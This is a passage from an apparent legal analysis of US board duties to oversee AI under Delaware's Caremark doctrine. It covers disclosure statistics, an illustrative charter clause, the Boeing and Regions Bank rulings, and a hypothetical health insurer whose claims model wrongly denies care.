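Debevoise's lawyers cite no evidence that directors defer in this way, and the same worry would apply to the financial expert on an audit committee. But many boards do depend on one director for AI expertise. ISS, a proxy adviser that competes with Glass Lewis, warns of a "lone expert" vulnerability in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), which covers 3,048 US companies. In the five sectors with the most AI-skilled boards, only 128 boards have two or more directors with AI skills. ISS's percentages imply that about two-thirds of the AI-skilled boards in those sectors have just one.

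The law does not require boards to include an AI expert. *Caremark* does not require directors to understand the inner workings of machine-learning models, as Matera notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). EY's investors did not expect an expert on every board either, and a few said that expertise should be proportionate to the company's investment in AI. That seems the best rule. It would put experts on a frontier developer's board and leave most other companies to train the directors they have. Training is also what Debevoise, Deloitte and EY agree on, yet Henderson and Smith report that only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed any AI training for directors from January through November 2025.

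### Relying on officers and advisers

Directors who lack technical knowledge can rely on people who have it. Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside advisers if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the adviser was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

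The statute does not list software among the sources on which directors may rely. A director who relies on an AI-produced analysis would presumably have to show that an officer or adviser presented it, or that it was part of the company's records. In an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog about AI-assisted management reports, Peregrine and Sorensen trace the right of reliance to the board's power to delegate daily operations to management.

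Gesser, Juergens and colleagues describe section 141(e) as a defense "in duty of care cases". That limit matters because a Caremark claim requires bad faith, and a director who acted in bad faith cannot have relied on anyone in good faith. The statute therefore adds little to the defense against such a claim, although reports that directors read and believed are useful evidence of their state of mind. The statute also cannot help directors who received no reports on the subject.

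Directors may not rely on experts blindly, but Delaware's statute, unlike Australian law, does not require them to make their own inquiry into an expert's report, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). Lawyers have long disagreed about how much protection the statute, Section 141(e), gives or should give. Atkins's *Reliance by Directors* (2014) argued that courts applied it in a way that did too little for conscientious directors. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010) argued that it should protect even directors with a personal interest in the decision. If courts reject that view, an AI expert on the board who owns shares in a vendor could lose the defense when the board buys from that vendor.

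### What companies disclose

Most of the available figures come from proxy statements. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a March 2026 Forum post by Wenger, reports Glass Lewis's review of the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies. Of these companies, 54% disclosed board oversight of AI. Among those that did, 63% named a committee as responsible and 37% named the full board. Across the whole index, 45% disclosed an AI policy and 28% disclosed both oversight and a policy. So about 26% disclosed oversight without a policy, 17% a policy without oversight, and 29% neither.

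Technology committees are still unusual. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reported in August 2026 that 17% of S&P 500 boards had one, up from 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead expanded the responsibilities of an existing committee, usually the audit committee.

Other counts give very different results:

| Who counted | Companies | Period | Board oversight of AI | At least one director with AI skills |
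|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | S&P 500 | September 2022 to September 2023 | over 15% | under 13% |
| Glass Lewis | S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% | not given |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | 8% | 16% |
| EY | S&P 500 | 2026 | not given | 37% |

The oldest row, which The D&O Diary summarized in 2024, is now out of date. Company size explains much of the difference between 54% and 8%, since the larger sample includes thousands of smaller companies. The figures also depend on definitions. JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) gives a separate ISS count, in which only 3.2% of S&P 500 companies explicitly identified AI as a board oversight issue in 2023 and more than 20% did in 2025. The 2023 figure is far below the 15% that ISS reported for the same index at about the same time.

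"AI expertise" is even harder to compare. EY counts companies that cite AI experience for a director, while ISS looks for "specialized AI skills". A former software executive might qualify under one definition but not the other. Companies also have a reason to describe experience generously now that investors ask about it. EY found that the share of S&P 500 companies citing such a director rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, but only 5% of individual directors have AI experience.

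None of these figures shows whether oversight works, because a company can name a committee that never discusses AI, or oversee AI without disclosing it. ISS goes too far when it infers from missing disclosures that most companies are adopting AI in a "policy vacuum". The figures do show that formal arrangements are spreading. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026), another Glass Lewis post on the Forum, found AI policies at about 21% of companies in the Russell 1000, a broader index, up from around 15% a year earlier. Nearly nine in ten disclosed board oversight of cybersecurity. In Europe, about seven in ten large companies already disclose board oversight of AI.

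### What investors expect

Wenger writes that most US investors favor formal oversight structures and transparent reporting. Glass Lewis's 2024 survey supports the claim about reporting better than the one about formal structures. In the survey, 65% of US investors wanted clear disclosure from every company, but only 49% wanted a charter or similar document to set out the board's role. Wenger also cites AI-related stockholder proposals as a sign of growing concern, though there were nine in both 2024 and 2025.

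Companies and investors disagree about how formal board oversight of AI should be. In 2025, ISS asked whether companies that use AI heavily should already assess its risks under a recognized global framework, such as the one published by NIST, a US standards agency. According to ISS-Corporate, 58% of investors said yes. *ISS Policy Survey Results* (2025) reports that 84% of the other respondents, mainly companies, considered this premature for most companies. An advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission has recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, but the recommendation is not binding.

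### Meta, Citigroup and Lockheed Martin

Wenger compares the 2025 filings of three companies that organize oversight differently.

| | Meta | Citigroup | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee | Technology Committee | Full board, with parts for three committees |
| Names directors with AI expertise | No | No | Yes |
| Discloses AI training for directors | No | Yes | Yes |

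Meta's committee covers the development and use of AI, along with content and the well-being of young users. Citigroup's committee reviews AI trends and management's policies on generative AI, and the bank's annual report discusses AI-enabled fraud. At Lockheed Martin, the audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, another committee looks at AI in classified programs, and the governance committee looks at a plan that includes ethics training for AI developers.

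Wenger rates Lockheed Martin's disclosure highest and suggests that it may explain why the company faced no stockholder proposals on AI, while Meta faced several. Industry is a simpler explanation, because ISS finds that such proposals mostly target large technology and e-commerce companies. Meta's arrangement puts AI under a committee whose job is compliance, which is an advantage for the duty of oversight that Wenger's comparison does not capture. Citigroup's description, as Wenger quotes it, focuses more on strategy and policy.

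### An illustrative charter clause and reporting schedule

The following wording is an illustration. It comes from no company's charter, and no court has reviewed it.

> The Committee oversees the safety of AI systems that could cause serious harm, and the Company's compliance with laws that apply to its development and use of artificial intelligence. The Chief Compliance Officer reports to the Committee on these matters each quarter and may meet with the Committee without other managers present. The Committee reports to the Board twice a year, and promptly after any event on the escalation list it has approved. The Committee may retain its own advisers at the Company's expense.

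| When | What directors receive | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Each quarter, to the committee | Changes to the map of AI uses; test and audit results, including failures; complaints; overdue repairs | Chief compliance officer |
| Twice a year, to the full board | The committee's findings; core AI projects; resources for AI and the share spent on compliance | Committee chair and the executive who leads on AI |
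| Once a year, to the full board | New laws; proposed changes to the charter and escalation list; director training | General counsel |
| Within 24 hours, to the committee chair | Death or serious injury linked to the company's AI; a regulator's notice of a suspected violation; any AI incident that the law requires the company to report; breakdown of an AI system that monitors compliance | Chief compliance officer or general counsel |

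The 24-hour limit matches the shortest deadline in California's SB 53, and a company outside that law could allow more time. A company that uses AI only for routine office work could make the quarterly report yearly and use its existing channels for everything else.

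## Judging the threat of liability when AI fails

No Delaware ruling on a Caremark claim about AI had been reported by early December 2026, so directors still have to judge the risk from rulings on other kinds of failure. The two recent rulings that matter most came from the Court of Chancery. In August 2026 it dismissed every claim against Boeing's directors over a plane that lost part of its fuselage in mid-air. In September 2025 it let a claim proceed against directors of Regions Bank, who had allegedly kept charging illegal fees while the bank looked for other income.

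### Lawsuits and warnings about AI

Stockholders have begun to sue over AI, but mainly about copyright or what companies told investors. In December 2025 Susana Kaszirer sued directors and officers of DoubleVerify, a company that checks whether real people see online ads. Her *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company billed customers for ads shown to bots and hid that customers were moving to platforms where its rivals could make better use of AI. The duty of oversight comes up only briefly, mostly in a claim for gross mismanagement near the end. As The D&O Diary's *Digital Ad Analytic Firm Hit with AI-Related Disclosure Suit* (2025) points out, most of the AI-related allegations concern AI that other people used. Kaszirer lists only public sources and infers what most of the directors knew from their seats on the board. A Delaware court would probably want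 much more before it inferred bad faith.

Other suits concern the material used to train AI. A union pension fund sued Adobe's executives in April 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Adobe Shareholder Derivative Suit 2026* (2026) calls this the first derivative suit over training on copyrighted works. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* reports three such suits against executives of Adobe and Microsoft, and Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports one against Apple's directors and executives. Microsoft and Apple are not incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's Caremark duty does not govern their boards.

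In November 2026, a shareholder sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, a Delaware company, accusing them of "an unlawful business strategy" that included training models on pirated datasets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026).

This theory resembles the one in *Massey*, a 2011 Delaware case about a mining company whose chief executive allegedly flouted safety laws to cut costs. The Court of Chancery held that nobody can be loyal to a company while knowingly making it break the law for profit. The Alphabet plaintiff has a harder case because people still dispute whether training on copyrighted works is illegal, so the directors may honestly have believed that it was lawful. Directors who knew that the copies were pirated would find it harder to claim that belief.

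Commentators have also started to warn particular boards. In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, a Fortune commentary, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argue that Nvidia's directors could face Caremark claims. They ask whether the board looked hard enough at a Singapore customer suspected of passing restricted chips to China, and at the chief executive's relationship with that customer's head. Nvidia says a review found no evidence of diversion. The commentary describes no Caremark suit against Nvidia and no failure of an AI system.

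Export controls are positive law, so they are at least the right kind of subject for a Caremark claim. But directors cannot consciously disregard a risk that nobody could foresee, so Sonnenfeld and Tian go too far when they conclude from the Blue Bell and 2021 Boeing cases that boards cannot simply trust management even on unforeseeable risks.

### The Boeing door plug

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines flight out of Portland had just reached 15,000 feet when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off the Boeing 737-9 MAX. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. According to Zurn, the fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. Boeing's workers removed four bolts to open the plug, replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs,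 and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the result.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 planes, capped production of the 737 MAX and identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. Public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma then sued 25 current and former directors and officers.

By then the settlement of the earlier case, over the two fatal crashes, had brought Boeing $237.5 million and a new Aerospace Safety Committee. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received registers of safety risks, updates on a program for employees to report concerns, and incident reports, which were due within 24 hours where practicable. The Audit Committee received a yearly report on compliance risks, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

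The plaintiffs could not say that Boeing lacked a reporting system, so they argued that the directors had ignored "dozens of red flags", and filled 95 pages of their complaint with extracts from the board's papers. They also argued, as in *Massey*, that the board had approved production targets it knew Boeing could not meet lawfully. Zurn found no sign in either argument that the directors had acted in bad faith. The targets broke no law, and managers had delayed them when problems arose. The board could therefore decide impartially whether the company should sue, so Zurn dismissed the case.

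A federal court had already let claims go forward over what Boeing told investors about safety. Zurn held that that ruling did not help the plaintiffs, because a misleading statement about oversight is different from a failure of oversight. By the same reasoning, a successful disclosure suit over AI would not by itself give stockholders a Caremark claim.

### What counts as a red flag

Yim and colleagues, the Fried Frank lawyers, draw four conditions from the opinion. A warning is a red flag only if:

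- it shows a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty;
- the directors actually saw it;
- it points to misconduct similar to what caused the harm;
- it concerns more than routine business risk.

Zurn treated reports about inexperienced workers, faulty parts from suppliers and work done out of sequence as business risk. Reports about debris left in aircraft, poor control of tools and retaliation against safety staff had no alleged connection with the accident. Board papers also mentioned formal FAA actions without giving their subject, so the directors had not seen that these concerned missing records of removed parts. (Yim and colleagues describe them as records about removing data from public registries, which is a mistake and a good reason to check a memorandum against the opinion.)

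The most difficult warning for the directors concerned "stamping", in which workers certify that a manufacturing step is complete. Some workers were certifying steps incorrectly. The directors learned from the 2023 compliance report that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn still saw no red flag, because managers had studied the causes, retrained staff and simplified instructions. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for boards that oversee AI, since a model's errors can also persist through several honest attempts to fix them.

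Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, a Forum post by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, presents it as an application of existing law. The post discloses that their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing and the defendants, so they have an interest in making the result look settled. Yim and colleagues think the ruling takes a narrower view of liability than other recent cases. Both readings have some support. Zurn took the tests from earlier decisions, but another judge might have given the plaintiffs the benefit of the doubt on stamping.

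### The delay at Regions Bank

From August 2018 to July 2021, Regions charged overdraft fees on purchases that it had approved when the customer had enough money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found the fees illegal, and in 2022 the bank paid $191 million in penalties and refunds. A stockholder, Katherine Brewer, sued to recover that money from the directors personally, according to Weinstein, Richter and Ranga in *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, another Fried Frank post on the Forum.

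McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, found "no straight-faced argument" that Regions lacked an information system, because two board committees covered the risk. The claim depended mainly on a draft lawsuit that the audit committee received in November 2019 from Jeffrey Lee, a former deputy general counsel. Lee alleged that the bank had fired him for objecting to the fees, and that executives meant to keep collecting them until they had a plan to replace the revenue.

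The bank settled with Lee and hired a law firm to review the practice. In December the audit committee's chair told the board that changes would take 14 to 18 months, and the fees continued for about 19 months.

The directors argued that acting slowly is not the same as doing nothing. McCormick replied that knowingly delaying the end of an illegal practice supports an inference of bad faith. The regulator had found that Regions could have stopped sooner but waited while it looked for replacement income. Hiring a law firm was not enough to protect the directors. Regions had also blacked out the firm's advice in the document it gave Brewer, so the court could not tell whether the lawyers had approved the delay.

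According to Yim and colleagues, Delaware courts have usually treated whistleblower complaints as accusations, not evidence. Lee's carried more weight because Lee's job had included identifying legal risks. McCormick did not hold that the directors had acted in bad faith, and conceded that some of their arguments "might ultimately prevail". In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*.

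Both boards knew about legal problems that lasted for years. Boeing's managers tried and failed to stop the stamping errors, while Regions could have stopped the fees but allegedly chose not to because of the cost. A board that learns an AI system is producing unlawful results will often be closer to Regions' position, because a company can usually switch a model off.

### Trials and settlements

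Other claims have survived recently, including, in January 2026, one about sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). Very few reach trial. On July 16, 2025, a trial began on an $8 billion claim by Meta's stockholders, who accused directors and officers of letting the company break its privacy commitments to regulators. Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls it perhaps the first Caremark trial involving a director of a public company. The parties settled the next day for a sum later disclosed as $190 million, so the court never ruled on the claim.

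In March 2026 the Court of Chancery finished hearing a trial involving Blue Bell. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, though their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

Delaware law does not let a company reimburse its directors for a judgment or settlement in a derivative suit, so the money usually comes from liability insurance. Policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only once a court has finally established it. Directors who lost a trial might have to pay themselves, and the plaintiffs might collect less, so both sides have a strong reason to settle before the court rules. For most directors, the realistic threat is years of litigation and a settlement paid by insurers.

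### Whether detailed records help plaintiffs

Boeing's plaintiffs built their case from papers that the company had to give them. If every report can become an exhibit, directors may prefer to receive fewer reports. Zurn warned that the plaintiffs' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The opinion also quotes the defendants' brief, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Updates on general risks may simply show that the system works.

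The ruling might tempt another board to keep its papers vague, because Boeing's directors benefited from reports that mentioned the FAA's actions without explaining them. That would be dangerous, because directors who deliberately avoid learning bad news breach the duty of oversight in one of the two ways that *Stone v. Ritter* describes.

In March 2025, Delaware amended section 220, the statute on books-and-records demands, to limit the records stockholders can obtain. Courts could previously order companies to hand over emails when formal records were not enough. A stockholder is now generally limited to a fixed list that includes board and committee minutes and materials given to directors in connection with actions they took. It is arguable whether this covers a report that directors heard but did not act on. The stockholder must also describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable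 particularity. A court can order other records only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, so a board gains little by not keeping any.

The limits hurt some plaintiffs more than others. A stockholder who claims that a board had no reporting system may need only minutes that never mention the subject. One who claims that directors ignored a red flag must show what they knew, and emails can be the best evidence of that. Brewer made her demand in 2022, before the change, and received about 20,000 pages. Much of what McCormick relied on came from minutes and papers that had reached the board or its committees, so a similar claim might still succeed.

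Plaintiffs cannot easily get around the limits. In the Boeing case, Zurn held in 2025 that the plaintiffs could not use discovery to show demand futility and had to rely on books and records, as Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) reports. The formal record now matters more to both sides. Directors can use it too, since Zurn read the board papers the defendants supplied to check whether the complaint had described those papers fairly.

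### A health insurer's claims model

In a hypothetical case, a health insurer incorporated in Delaware uses a model to screen requests for treatment. After an update, the model starts rejecting rehabilitation stays that the insurer's policies cover, and staff confirm the rejections without reading the files. Patients go without care, and the company pays $300 million in fines and compensation. A stockholder then sues the directors to recover the money.

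A court would very likely accept that the board should have monitored claims handling. McCormick found it reasonably conceivable that overdraft practices were a central compliance risk at Regions because it offered retail banking, and deciding claims is at least as central to an insurer. Claims handling is also subject to positive law, such as California's ban, in force since January 2025, on health plans using AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary.

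If the directors received no reports on claims handling, the stockholder has a good chance of getting past a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell's board was in a similar position, as, allegedly, were the former directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery called the Teligent case "about as close to an utter failure" of reporting "as it gets", according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed beyond motion*.

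The result would probably be different if the audit committee had received quarterly reports on claims compliance that never mentioned the model. The board would then have had a reporting system, though a poor one for AI, and Delaware courts do not judge how good a system is. A board faces a much greater risk of liability if it hears nothing about a central legal obligation than if it hears about the obligation but not about the AI.

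Suppose a committee did get quarterly reports on the model. They show that patients who appeal win 9% of the time, up from 3% before the update. Managers retrain the model and have doctors check some of its rejections, but the figure falls only to 7%. After the *Boeing* ruling, a court would probably dismiss the claim, because the directors had been told of the problem and managers were working on it.

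But these directors would lack one of the defenses that Boeing's directors had. Many of the warnings at Boeing were unrelated to missing bolts, whereas a report of wrongful denials describes the same misconduct that later cost the insurer $300 million. The insurer's directors would have to rely on how well they responded. Bongiorno and colleagues observe that because AI systems are opaque, it is harder to diagnose what went wrong after an incident. That could explain why honest attempts at repair failed for a few quarters, but it would be a weak excuse for leaving the model in use for years, because the insurer could return to human reviewers without understanding the fault.

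In the worst version, the general counsel tells the board that the denials are illegal. Managers estimate that human review would cost $80 million a year, and the directors agree to keep the model running for 14 months while the company finds savings elsewhere. The claim would very probably survive, as it did at Regions, even if the board hired a law firm to study the problem. However much money the decision saved, the business judgment rule would not protect it.

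The same 14 months could be defensible if the directors had stopped the automatic denials at once, paid for human review and used the time to build a better model.
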